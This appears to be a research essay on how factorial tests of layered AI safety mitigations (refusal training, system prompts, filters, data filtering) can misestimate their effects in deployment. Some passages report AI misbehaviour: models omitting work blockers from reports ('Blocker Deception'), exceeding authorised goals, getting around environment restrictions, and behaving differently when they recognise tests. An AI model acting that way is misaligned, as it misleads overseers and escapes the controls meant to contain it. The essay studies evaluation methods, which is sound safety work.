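The error depends on how the interaction differs between the groups. Let p be the share of operators who normally write a prompt. Let I_P and I_N be the interactions within groups P and N, each defined as the effect of refusal training with the prompt minus its effect without. Provided that refusal training does not change who writes a prompt, subtracting one formula from the other gives

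single-intervention effect − usage-weighted effect = p(1 − p)(I_P − I_N)

In World 1, I_N is −20 − 20 = −40 points and I_P is 0 − (−40) = +40 points. The right-hand side is ½ × ½ × 80 = 20 points, which is the gap between the −10 measured in the test and the true effect of +10. In World 2, both interactions and the gap are zero. An interaction test estimates the average of I_N and I_P, but the error depends on the difference between them. In World 1, that average is zero even though the error is 20 points, because the two interactions are equal in size and opposite in sign.

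The error also depends on p, because the factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the operators write a prompt. If only 5% did, the factor would be 0.0475, and the same 80-point difference between the groups' interactions would produce an error of 3.8 points.

Epidemiologists call the two comparisons interaction and effect modification. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* illustrates them with the effect of adult nutrition on type II diabetes. There is an interaction if the effect of changing adult nutrition depends on the level at which researchers set childhood nutrition. Effect modification means that the effect differs between people who actually had different childhood nutrition. It requires only adult nutrition to have a causal role, since childhood nutrition may just be a marker of other differences between people.

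In World 1, there is no average interaction but strong effect modification. When every operator's prompt is left alone, refusal training adds 20 points of harm in group N and none in group P. A factorial test that sets every prompt can measure interactions, but it can't measure effect modification unless the tester also knows each operator's normal choice. The single-intervention effect is an average over those groups with their prompts left alone.

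The developer could get some warning from a different comparison. Among deployments with neither mitigation, the harm rate is 50% in the test and 40% in production. Among those with only the prompt, it is 20% in the test and 10% in production. These rates would match if the two groups of operators were alike, so the mismatch shows that they differ. But the mismatch is the same in both worlds, so the developer can't use it to determine whether refusal training helps. A match would not have settled the question either, because the groups could respond alike without refusal training and differently with it.

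### Mitigations that can only help

Factorial results do not determine the single-intervention effect even if we assume, as a developer might, that World 1 is impossible because refusal training can't make harmful answers more common. Duarte includes this assumption in the theorem as monotonicity, which means that neither treatment ever moves an outcome in the wrong direction.

A hypothetical example shows why factorial results aren't enough. The unit is the conversation, and half of conversations normally carry a safety prompt. In both halves, 80% of conversations end harmlessly under every setting. The other 20% are risky, and what prevents harm in them depends on which possible world we are in.

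| | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations that normally have no prompt | Refusal training prevents harm, the prompt makes no difference | Only the two together prevent harm |
| Risky conversations that normally have a prompt | The prompt prevents harm, refusal training makes no difference | Either one prevents harm |

In this example, neither mitigation ever causes a harmful answer. In both worlds, harm occurs in 20% of factorial-test conversations with neither mitigation, 10% with either one alone, and none with both. In production data from before refusal training, harm occurs in 20% of conversations without a prompt and in none with a prompt.

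In World 3, adding refusal training eliminates the harm in conversations without a prompt, and the overall rate falls from 10% to zero. In World 4 it has no effect, because preventing harm in the risky conversations without a prompt takes both mitigations. The factorial test again gives a 10-point reduction in each world, with no interaction. So a developer who accepts monotonicity can be confident that refusal training doesn't increase harm, but can't conclude from these data that it reduces harm.

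### A case in which no weights are right

In the examples so far, the two simple effects are equal, so the choice of weights makes no difference. Duarte simulates a case where the weights matter but none of them recovers the true effect. The true single-intervention effect of A is +0.24, meaning that A raises the probability of the outcome by 24 percentage points. The simple effects are −0.55 with B off and +0.04 with B on.

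Weighting the two effects, −0.55 and +0.04, equally gives −0.25. In this simulation 80% of units naturally have B on, and weighting by that share gives about −0.08 (Duarte's paper gives −0.07). Both averages have the wrong sign, and no weighted average of the two effects can exceed +0.04, so none can reach the single-intervention effect of +0.24.

Duarte's formula for the outcome compares the value of B with the value the unit would naturally have had. When the two agree, A raises the probability of the outcome by 0.24. When the experimenter has switched B away from its natural value, A lowers the probability by about 0.75 on average. Turning B off for everyone switches it for 80% of units, and turning B on for everyone switches it for 20%:

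B off: 0.8 × (−0.75) + 0.2 × 0.24 = −0.55

B on: 0.2 × (−0.75) + 0.8 × 0.24 = +0.04

In ordinary use nobody switches B, so the effect is +0.24 throughout. The experimenter's own intervention on B produces the negative results.

Duarte built this case from logic gates, and it proves only that such a reversal is possible. A milder version could plausibly occur with safety prompts. An operator who normally uses one may have designed the rest of the product around it, for instance by telling the model elsewhere to follow the safety rules above. If a tester deletes the prompt, that instruction refers to rules that are no longer there, which may confuse the model. The test would then measure the effect of refusal training under conditions no customer would encounter.

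### Why pooling the two kinds of data does not help

The factorial test removes confounding and production data preserve operators' real choices, so combining them might identify the effect. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, give an algorithm that takes a causal diagram and a list of the experiments that researchers have run, and determines whether those data identify a given effect. They prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning that if it cannot identify an effect, no other method can do so from the diagram and the data alone.

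Applied to Duarte's diagram, the algorithm has three steps.

1. Imagine setting A, and list the variables that still influence the outcome, along with the outcome itself. These are B and Y.
2. Check whether unobserved causes connect them. They do, so B and Y form a single block, and the algorithm has to treat them together.
3. Look for one data set in which the researchers left the whole block alone, and which by itself identifies how B and Y behave when A is set. The factorial data fail because the tester set B. The production data leave B alone, but unobserved causes also connect A to B and Y, so these data fail too.

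The third step explains why pooling data sets does not help here. Kivva and colleagues prove that, for each block, at least one data set must be sufficient by itself, so researchers can't combine the unconfounded part of one data set with the natural behaviour of B from another. This confirms Duarte's result with a separate argument that doesn't rely on either author's numerical examples.

Their proof assumes positivity, which means that every combination of A, B and Y sometimes occurs in production. Lee and colleagues' 2019 algorithm for the same problem did not assume this, and Kivva and colleagues show that it could classify an effect as identified when two different answers fitted the data. Positivity does not hold in the running example, because no operator yet has refusal training, but the two worlds in that example are enough to prove that factorial results do not fix the single-intervention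 effect.

Extra experiments can be informative even when they don't identify an effect. *CIDER-FM* (2026), a paper on estimating effects from mixed collections of experiments, points out that data from experiments on other variables can narrow the range of possible values for the effect or leave it unchanged. Duarte calculates such ranges for two treatments.

### When the focal mitigation changes the others

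Duarte's theorem assumes that A does not affect B. Operators' reactions to A can make factorial results misleading even without confounding, as in the example with 4chan data. The same can happen with refusal training.

Keep the four averages from the running example (50%, 20%, 40% and 10%), but now suppose that all operators are alike, so those who write a prompt have the same harm rates as those who don't. Half of them write one. The harm rate in production is then

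E[Y_0] = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%

It is higher than the 25% in the earlier version because prompts no longer go to the deployments where they do the most good. Suppose next that refusal training makes the model look safe enough without a prompt, and the share of operators who write one falls from 50% to 20%:

E[Y_1] = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%

Harm falls by 1 point, although the factorial test showed a 10-point reduction both with and without the prompt. The result depends on how operators react.

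| Share with a prompt after refusal training | Harm rate | Change from 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | −13 |
| 50% (no reaction) | 25% | −10 |
| 20% | 34% | −1 |
| 10% | 37% | +2 |

With refusal training in place, the harm rate for each operator who drops the prompt rises from 10% to 40%. Refusal training therefore stops being worthwhile if fewer than about 17% of operators have a prompt.

In the terms of Robins and colleagues, refusal training has two controlled direct effects, one with the prompt fixed off and one with it fixed on. Both are −10 points. The total effect is only −1 point because it includes operators' reactions.

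The pure direct effect, with the prompts left as they were, is 25% − 35% = −10 points. The rest of the total effect, which Robins and colleagues call the total indirect effect, is the amount the change in prompts adds once refusal training is in place, or 34% − 25% = +9 points. A factorial test that sets every prompt prevents the reaction that produces these 9 points, so no analysis of its results can recover them. Production data from before the change give only the old share of prompts.

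Some evidence suggests that people rewrite prompts when models change. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for more advanced models, though in this case one company controlled both the model and the prompt. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) advises developers that recent models need less step-by-step coaching than earlier ones, but it also describes instruction files that keep growing because old guidance stays in place when a new model arrives. Both articles are about instructions for coding, and operators may be slower to delete safety rules than programming tips. Researchers would have to measure the size of the reaction, and perhaps its direction, for the prompts in question.

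Comparing operators who already use different models may not show how operators react to a mitigation. Suppose a developer sells one model with refusal training and one without, and finds that operators use fewer safety prompts with the first. Refusal training may have led operators to drop their prompts, or operators with low-risk products may have chosen that model and never needed a prompt.

Jeunen, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) proved that this ambiguity can arise in *Disentangling Causal Effects from Sets of Interventions*, using two models with treatments X₁ and X₂, each of which can take any numerical value. In production data from either model, X₂ is always twice X₁. The outcome in both models is the product of the two treatments plus random noise, so experiments that set both treatments also give identical results.

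The models differ in why X₂ is twice X₁. In the first, raising X₁ by one unit causes X₂ to rise by two. In the second, it causes X₂ to rise by only one, and a hidden factor that varies with X₁ accounts for the rest. If researchers set only X₁, to a value x, the average outcome is 2x² in the first model and x² in the second. At x = 3, these averages are 18 and 9. Researchers cannot determine which model is correct from production data or joint experiments.

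Confounding and reactions can also occur together. The general formula is

E[Y_a] = P(B_a=0) E[Y_a0 | B_a=0] + P(B_a=1) E[Y_a1 | B_a=1]

where B_a is the value that B takes after the developer sets A to a. The developer now needs to know how many operators would change their prompts and also which ones. Return to Worlds 1 and 2, with their two groups of operators, and suppose that prompt use falls from 50% to 20% because three in five of group P's operators drop their prompts. Assume that those who do so are typical of their group. Harm then rises from 25% to 38% in World 1 and from 25% to 30% in World 2. Refusal training, which lowered harm by 10 points in World 2 when operators left their prompts alone, now raises it by 5.

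## Which safety evaluations have the problem

The examples so far have involved operators who write their own safety prompts. A developer that sells a finished chatbot could object that it has no such operators. It filters the training data, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, writes the system prompt and runs the output filter, so it sets every mitigation itself and none takes a natural value. If so, a factorial test would show exactly what changing one mitigation does in use.

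### When the developer sets everything

The objection is right if B has one known value in all use, whatever the developer does with A, and the tester ran the cells with B at that value. Unobserved causes then can't confound B, because it never varies, and the single-intervention effect is a simple effect that the tester can estimate by comparing two cells.

The developer can still misstate a mitigation's effect by reporting the main effect. In the first invented test, a developer who puts the safety prompt on every conversation should expect the output filter to remove 2 points of harm, but the main effect is 7. The gap can grow with more mitigations. Four other mitigations can be combined in sixteen ways, and the main effect weights these combinations equally, although users encounter only one.

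A developer who always applies every mitigation can also check its test against production records. Duarte notes that ordinary records match the cell with neither treatment only when nobody would naturally receive either. This developer's records instead match the cell with every mitigation on. If the harm rates in the two differ, the settings can't be the reason, so the test conversations are probably unlike real ones, which is a problem for any kind of test.

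A mitigation can be constant in one product and vary in another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, covers this failure under "Blocker Deception". According to the announcement, extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. OpenAI controls those instructions, so it can test a further change to the model with them in place and correctly estimate the change's effect in Codex. Another company that builds a coding tool on the same model writes its own instructions, so OpenAI's result may not hold there.

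The objection therefore holds for some products, but it fails when operators or users choose a mitigation, when someone retunes it after another mitigation changes, when nobody tested the setting in use, or when several treatments share one name.

### When operators or users choose

System prompts are the clearest case. *AISPA* (2026) audited 88 prompts from real AI products: 37 from general-purpose chatbots, 25 from coding assistants, 12 from specialised applications, 9 from autonomous agents and 5 from search and research tools. Some of these products come from companies that train their own models, such as the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, and others, such as Notion AI, are built largely on other companies' models. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) collected 407 prompts from 62 vendors to study how much of their text concerns safety, how much text vendors reuse and how prompts change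 between releases.

These public collections show that many companies write system prompts, but not what share of conversations includes a safety prompt, since one popular product may handle more conversations than hundreds of small ones. Many of the prompts were also leaked, and people are more likely to leak the prompt of a famous product than that of an insurance company's internal assistant.

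A bigger gap in the evidence is that neither study set out to measure whether operators who write safety prompts have riskier users than those who don't. A developer could check this in its own logs by comparing requests to products with and without safety prompts, but none appears to have published such a comparison. Operators with riskier users plausibly write more careful prompts, but for now that is an assumption.

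Filters can vary between users even when the developer runs them. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological misuse, notes in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's biological classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, could be disabled for trusted access. Similarly, InfoQ (2026) reports that the production version of GPT-6 Astra restricts advanced offensive cybersecurity tasks, while OpenAI plans to offer broader defensive capabilities through a programme named Daybreak. In both cases, the developer sets the restriction according to who the user is. Vetted researchers probably ask more technical questions than the public and are less likely to have bad intentions, so the average effect of refusal training with the filter off, measured on everyone's requests, may be a poor guide to its effect on these researchers' requests.

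Business customers may also have safeguards of their own. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested software that sits between a language model and a company's records. Its three safety layers hide actions the user has no permission to take, check each action before it runs, and ask a person to confirm sensitive ones. They switched off all three layers together but left the company's own checks in place. In 25 trials without the layers, the system changed the wrong record twice and attempted three unauthorised actions, which the company's checks stopped. In 25 trials with the layers on, nothing unsafe happened.

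The layers therefore prevented two unsafe actions in this company, and might have prevented five in a company without such checks. These counts are far too small for a precise estimate, and because the three layers were switched off together, comparing the two totals can't separate their effects. But the counts do show that the result depends on the customer's own checks. Sohail and Haider say that a different application would have different controls. A developer who sells the software to many companies would need to know which controls each one has, and whether companies with weak controls also have riskier uses for it.

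### When one mitigation is retuned after another changes

A developer that controls every mitigation can still have the problem, because it may set mitigation B differently after changing mitigation A. Suppose a developer continues refusal training until the model gives harmful answers to no more than 5% of test requests (an invented figure), and is now considering data filtering.

| | Refusal examples used | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
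|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | 10,000 | 5% | 8% |
| Filtered data, same refusal training | 10,000 | 2% | 8% |
| Filtered data, refusal training stopped at the target | 4,000 | 5% | 4% |

In a factorial test that fixes refusal training at 10,000 examples, filtering reduces harm by 3 points and doesn't change how often the model refuses harmless requests. In practice, however, a developer who uses filtering would stop refusal training after 4,000 examples. Harm would stay at 5%, and the benefit of filtering would be that the model refuses half as many harmless requests.

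The mistake is to treat refusal training as fixed when the developer fixes the target. There is no confounding here, because the developer follows a known rule.

OpenAI's latest release shows how quickly retuning can make a test's results out of date. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. In one task, the model had to get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders, and SecureBio counted how often each version refused.

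| Safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Refusals by the model only, first version | 2.1% |
| Refusals by the model only, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 97.9 points on the first version but added nothing on the updated version, which refused every request even without them. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and the updated configurations on 6 November, so the first estimate of the classifiers' effect was out of date within eleven days, before the public release on 17 November. The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of harm. The first version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which reduced the direct risk but could still have taught a user something.

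Earlier pre-release models had refused all of these requests with the classifiers off, so the update restored a protection that the new model had lost. The same pattern appears elsewhere in the release. In the system card summary discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reports that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

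Suppose a change in training data had caused the drop from 100% to 2.1%. A test that held the other safeguards fixed would measure a 97.9-point loss from that change. But the updated model refused everything, so the effect after retuning would be zero. The first figure could be useful for describing how much work the developer had to do to repair the damage, and the second for describing what users would experience.

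These documents are good evidence that a developer retunes refusals when a new model behaves badly. But a new model differs from its predecessor in many ways, so the documents don't show how much a developer would retune refusals after changing only the training data or a filter. There is even less evidence about operators. The cases of shortened and lengthened instructions described earlier concern coding tools. A history of prompts, like the one in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, can show that vendors rewrote their prompts between releases, but it can't by itself show that they did so because the model changed.

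### When nobody tested the deployed setting

Developers often test models with some safeguards off because they reasonably want to know what a model could do if someone got past them. But the result is a simple effect with B off, and most users have B on.

OpenAI built one such test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports on the GPT-6 Astra launch page that, without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised goal in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

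The new model clearly behaves better without safeguards. If the safeguards never make matters worse, the improvement with them on could be anywhere from 0 to 48 points. OpenAI wrote before the launch that its production safeguards at the time would probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which is a reason to expect a figure near the bottom of that range. If they would also have stopped most of the 48%, changing the model mainly protects users when the safeguards fail. A test that leaves the safeguards out can't measure how often that happens.

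Tests of OpenAI's later GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna models have the same limitation, as OpenAI cautioned that they left out system-level controls. *OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks* (Bao, 2026) describes the results in the October system card. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna got around restrictions in its environment at a rate of 15.9%, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The rate fell from 34% to 28% between the two Sol models. OpenAI also said that the models increasingly recognise tests, and sometimes mistake the obstacles in them for prompt injection, an attack hidden in text that the model reads. Testing with the production controls on would therefore be closer to real use but might not reproduce it, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

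A test can also use the right setting but change too many things at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks, which resemble real work much more closely than an artificial puzzle does. But OpenAI had improved Astra's alignment through changes ranging from the mix of training data to the way it graded answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs. The comparison therefore gives the combined effect of all the differences between the two models. To find the effect of the data alone, OpenAI would need to compare Astra with a version that used the old data and the new grading.

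### When one label covers several treatments

Potential outcomes such as Y_10 make sense only if A=1 and B=0 each describe one definite treatment. Duarte assumes this as part of the standard stable unit treatment value assumption. Safety mitigations often violate it because people use the same name for quite different interventions.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how system prompts change what happens inside a model, used 20 prompts that show how widely system prompts can vary. One safety prompt tells the model never to provide harmful, unethical or illegal information. Another tells it to refuse requests related to violence, hacking or illegal activities, and a third tells it to put user safety first and be cautious when unsure. A tester might code all three as B=1. The prompts that would count as B=0 vary even more. They include an empty prompt, one that casts the model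 as a Shakespearean actor, and one that tells the model it has no restrictions, which is closer to an attack than to a missing safeguard.

The mix of versions in a test can change the result. Suppose that an output filter removes 2 points of harm alongside the general safety prompt and 10 points alongside the one about violence and hacking, because the second leaves more kinds of harm for the filter to catch. A test that uses the two prompts equally often gives an effect of 6 points "with a safety prompt". If nine in ten operators use the general prompt, and operators are otherwise alike, the average effect in use is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 points. This error can arise even if no one behaves unusually or reacts to anything, because B=1 covers a different mix of prompts in the test than in use.

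The meaning of "refusal training" has changed over time. In August 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduced a method that trains a model to be as helpful as it safely can, rather than mainly to comply or refuse. OpenAI's example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a celebration or building explosives. A model trained on refusals may refuse to answer, which leaves an output filter nothing to block, whereas a model trained on safe completions may give a partial answer that the filter has to classify. The filter's effect may therefore depend on which training the model received, even though a summary table might list both as "refusal training".

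If the same refusal examples affect a model trained on filtered data differently from one trained on unfiltered data, the difference is an ordinary interaction, which a factorial test can measure. But developers usually adjust the examples to each model's mistakes. The two cells then contain different training, and the comparison mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the adjustments. Developers also add refusal examples at different stages. In *Safety Pretraining* the examples were part of the main training data, but many developers add them only after the main training is finished.

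Clear labels help readers tell which model a result describes. SecureBio numbered the two GPT-6.2 versions that it tested without classifiers, so readers can see that 2.1% and 100% are results for different versions. If it had reported only a figure for "classifiers off", readers couldn't have told which version it was for.

### The four mitigations in closed models

The problem comes from the other mitigations in a test, not the focal one. A developer that studies data filtering alongside system prompts has to worry about who writes the prompts, even though it controls the data completely. So it helps to consider how each mitigation, as B, affects a test of the others. In a closed model, the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), and users reach the model only through services run by the developer or approved hosts.

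Data filtering causes the least trouble when another mitigation is being tested. The developer chooses the data once for each model, every user gets the same version, and changing it requires an expensive training run. A test of an output filter on the deployed model therefore already uses a model trained on the right data. The problem arises when data filtering is the focal mitigation, because the developer may respond by changing any of the mitigations added later.

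All users of a closed model normally also get the same refusal training, but the developer can adjust it within days, as the GPT-6.2 case shows. Some developers also let customers train a hosted model further, which makes refusal training partly the customer's choice. Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn in a framework discussed below that this further training can override a model's safeguards.

System prompts vary most. The developer knows the prompt in its own chatbot or coding agent and can test with it, but in products that other companies build, the prompt varies between operators and may change when the model does. A single factorial test can therefore estimate the mitigation's effect correctly for the developer's own product but incorrectly for its business customers' products.

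External filters fall in between. A filter that screens all traffic has only one setting, so a tester can leave it on. The setting varies if some users are exempt or operators add their own filters. The developer may also adjust a filter's threshold after retraining the model, for instance to keep the number of wrongly blocked requests steady. "Filter on" then refers to a different filter before and after the adjustment.

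### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on managing the risks of such models. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer, published it in November 2026. It adapts an earlier framework that assumed the developer could control access, monitor use and withdraw a model, none of which is possible once the weights are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues write that a closed model can be assessed as its provider intends to run it, with its system prompt, refusal training and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, evaluators have to consider a range of versions that other people might make.

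The mitigations differ in how well they survive release. Tse and colleagues describe data filtering as one of the most durable defences, because a user can't reactivate a capability that the model never learned. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had patched afterwards. But a user can still supply the missing information, for instance through a search tool. Refusal training is less durable, because training on a few harmful examples can undo it and even training for an innocent purpose can weaken it. Anyone who runs the model can write the system prompt and easily switch off guard models, which are filters supplied alongside the main model. Guard models still help to prevent accidents and deter unskilled attackers.

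At one point the framework states that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. This seems to conflict with its account of data filtering, which also stays in the weights and appears to last longer. Either way, other people decide the natural value of almost every mitigation after release.

The choice to remove refusal training is also likely to produce strong confounding, because people who want answers to dangerous requests have the most reason to remove it. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that data filtering is the focal mitigation and that 20,000 of a million conversations use versions of the model without refusal training. Half of those 20,000 contain a dangerous request, compared with one in a thousand of the rest. Filtering prevents a harmful answer to 40% of dangerous requests when refusal training is gone, but only 2%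 when it is intact, because the model then refuses nearly all of them anyway.

| | Conversations | Dangerous requests | Harmful answers that filtering prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without refusal training | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| With refusal training | 980,000 | 980 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,980 | 4,020 |

Suppose a tester runs a representative sample of these conversations through every cell of a factorial test. Per million conversations, filtering prevents 4,392 harmful answers if every conversation uses a model without refusal training (40% of 10,980) and about 220 if none does (2% of 10,980). Weighting these by usage gives 0.02 × 4,392 + 0.98 × 220, or about 303. The true figure is 4,020, about 13 times as large. The weights are correct, but the estimate is too low because it treats the 20,000 conversations that use a model without refusal training as typical, when they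 contain most of the dangerous requests.

A developer of open weights would struggle to make even this incorrect estimate. Tse and colleagues stress that it can't observe how people use, adapt or pass on the model, so it doesn't know the 2% figure. It can monitor modified versions on public hosting sites and look at abuse of similar closed models, but these signals are indirect, and the worst users have good reason to stay off public sites.

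Tse and colleagues recommend worst-case tests, in which evaluators try to remove the safeguards and measure what the model can then do. Evaluators can do this by setting B, without knowing the natural values. In the invented example, a worst-case test would also be a much better guide than the usage-weighted figure, because the effect without refusal training (4,392) is close to the true total. But if most of the harm came from careless users of the unmodified model, the test would exaggerate the benefit of filtering. The result also depends on the evaluator's skill, since a determined group might remove safeguards that an evaluator couldn't.

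Whether an evaluation has this problem can change when the developer releases the model in a new way. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and finally published the weights. Tests of the hosted version could have kept the developer's filters at their real settings. Once the weights were public, those results applied only to people who kept the filters. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training data, later training, tools or the mode of release.

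### What a test identifies

For each mitigation, labeled B, the table shows what a factorial test that fixes B can identify about A. This assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that each label stands for one treatment. If a test includes several other mitigations, even one that varies or responds can make the simple effects differ from the single-intervention effect.

| Other mitigation (B) | Who sets it | Does it vary in use? | Does it respond to changes in A? | What the test identifies about A |
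|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering, closed model | Developer | No, for a given model | Rarely, because retraining is costly | Single-intervention effect, if the tester used the deployed data |
| Refusal training, closed model | Developer, and some customers who train the model further | Little | Yes, if the developer trains to a target | Effect at a fixed amount of refusal training |
| System prompt, developer's own product | Developer | Little | Sometimes, as the Codex instructions suggest | Single-intervention effect, if the prompt stays the same |
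| System prompt, operators' products | Operators | Yes | Plausibly, but the size is unknown | Simple effects only |
| External filter, closed model | Developer, and operators who add their own | Yes, if some users have exemptions | Possibly, through its threshold | Single-intervention effect where the filter is always on and unchanged |
| Data filtering, open-weight model | Developer, but others can supply the missing information | Yes, after further training or with search tools | Unknown | Effect for the model as released |
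| Refusal training, open-weight model | Developer, then anyone who modifies the model | Yes | Unknown | Simple effects with the training intact or removed |
| System prompt or filter, open-weight model | Whoever runs the model | Yes | Unknown | Simple effects only |

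## How much safety mitigations change one another's effects

When operators or users set B, a factorial test gives only the simple effects of A. Both simple effects would equal the single-intervention effect if A changed the outcome by the same amount in every unit at every setting of B, and if changing A did not change B. Estimating that effect would then not require knowing B's natural value. The first condition, additivity, can serve as an identifying assumption, but safeguards that act one after another generally violate it.

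### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50% of risky requests. Refusal training (A) halves that rate, and an output filter (B) independently removes 90% of any remaining harmful answers.

| | No output filter (B=0) | Output filter (B=1) |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training (A=0) | 50% | 5% |
| Refusal training (A=1) | 25% | 2.5% |
| Effect of refusal training | −25 points | −2.5 points |

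Refusal training prevents ten times as many harmful answers without the filter as with it. In general, if the harm rate starts at h, mitigation A removes a share a of it and mitigation B removes a share b, then A's effect is −ah without B and −ah(1 − b) with B. The interaction is the difference, abh, which here is 0.5 × 0.9 × 50 = 22.5 points. There is no interaction on a proportional scale, but a developer who wants to know how many harmful answers a mitigation prevents needs the figure in points.

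A large interaction would remain even if the two mitigations did not act independently. With the filter on, only 5% of requests still lead to harm, so refusal training can lower the rate by 5 points at most. It would lower the rate by the full 5 points if it stopped every harmful answer that the filter misses, and not at all if it stopped only answers that the filter would have caught anyway. In every case, its effect is at least 20 points smaller with the filter than without it.

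The average interaction doesn't show what happens in individual conversations. Suppose neither mitigation ever causes harm. The interaction then equals the share of conversations in which either mitigation alone would prevent harm, minus the share in which only the two together would prevent it. In the table, these shares could be 22.5% and zero, or 25% and 2.5%. An average interaction of zero could mean that neither kind of conversation exists or that both are equally common, as in World 4 earlier.

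### Filters around one model

The layers are easiest to separate when they are filters around an unchanged model. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, whose input filter appeared in the opening example, also tested an output review. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 720 prompts that two benchmarks label harmful and 250 harmless ones. Jev scores each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The strict input filter blocked prompts scoring 0.5 or more, and the looser one blocked those scoring 0.9 or more. In one version with the looser filter, Jev also reviewed the model's answers to prompts scoring between 0.3 and 0.9.

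| Input filter | Output review | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 1.2% |
| Strict | None | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 10.8% |
| Looser | None | 47 of 720 (6.5%) | 1.6% |
| Looser | Borderline prompts | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 4.0% |

Loosening the input filter let through 30 more harmful prompts, and the output review then stopped 7. The third row, which *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reconstructs from recorded outcomes, separates these two changes. Comparing only the second and fourth rows combines them, which might wrongly suggest that adding output review makes a system less safe.

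The effect of output review behind the looser filter is therefore about 1 point. The study gives no result for output review without an input filter, so it does not test the interaction. A rough calculation suggests the interaction is large. The review blocked 7 of the 36 answers to harmful prompts that reached it. At the same rate, it would have blocked about 102 of the 527 answers that the unfiltered model gave, or 14 points. The true figure is probably higher, because the input filter had already removed the prompts with the highest scores.

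The researchers could fill the empty cell without running the model again because they had stored Jev's output scores for all 774 answers that were not refusals, including answers to prompts that the input filter would have blocked. They also applied every combination to the same stored answers, so they can see for each prompt whether either filter would be enough, which is normally impossible to observe. This works because a filter only blocks an answer or lets it through, whereas refusal training changes the answer itself.

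These counts are imperfect measures of harm. A co-author checked 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe. The study also tested only one target model, so the results don't show how the filters' effect would change if a developer retrained that model.

### Data filtering and circuit-breaking

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest grid that includes data filtering. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered out text related to biological threats. The strong filter dropped any document with two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. The weak filter did the same in that phase, but in a shorter final phase it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which let some back in.

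The second mitigation was circuit-breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text and tries to preserve them for harmless text. A stronger version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist. The researchers tested all nine combinations of three data settings and three kinds of later training.

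The paper shows most of these results as charts. The numbers are in *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page that the research group EleutherAI published with its models. Each number is the percentage of biology questions a model answered correctly, averaged over two formats. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so a lower score is safer. Guessing would score 25%.

| Later training | Unfiltered data | Weak filter | Strong filter | Effect of strong filter |
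|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.66 | 30.38 | 29.90 | −9.76 |
| Circuit-breaking | 29.29 | 26.12 | 25.56 | −3.73 |
| Circuit-breaking with adversarial training | 25.93 | 26.92 | 25.87 | −0.06 |

Strong filtering removed almost 10 points by itself, under 4 points alongside circuit-breaking, and essentially nothing alongside the stronger version of circuit-breaking. As in the arithmetic above, the filter had almost nothing left to remove in the last case, because the stronger version had already brought the unfiltered model to within 1 point of guessing. A remove-one test of the full set would therefore have made the filter look useless.

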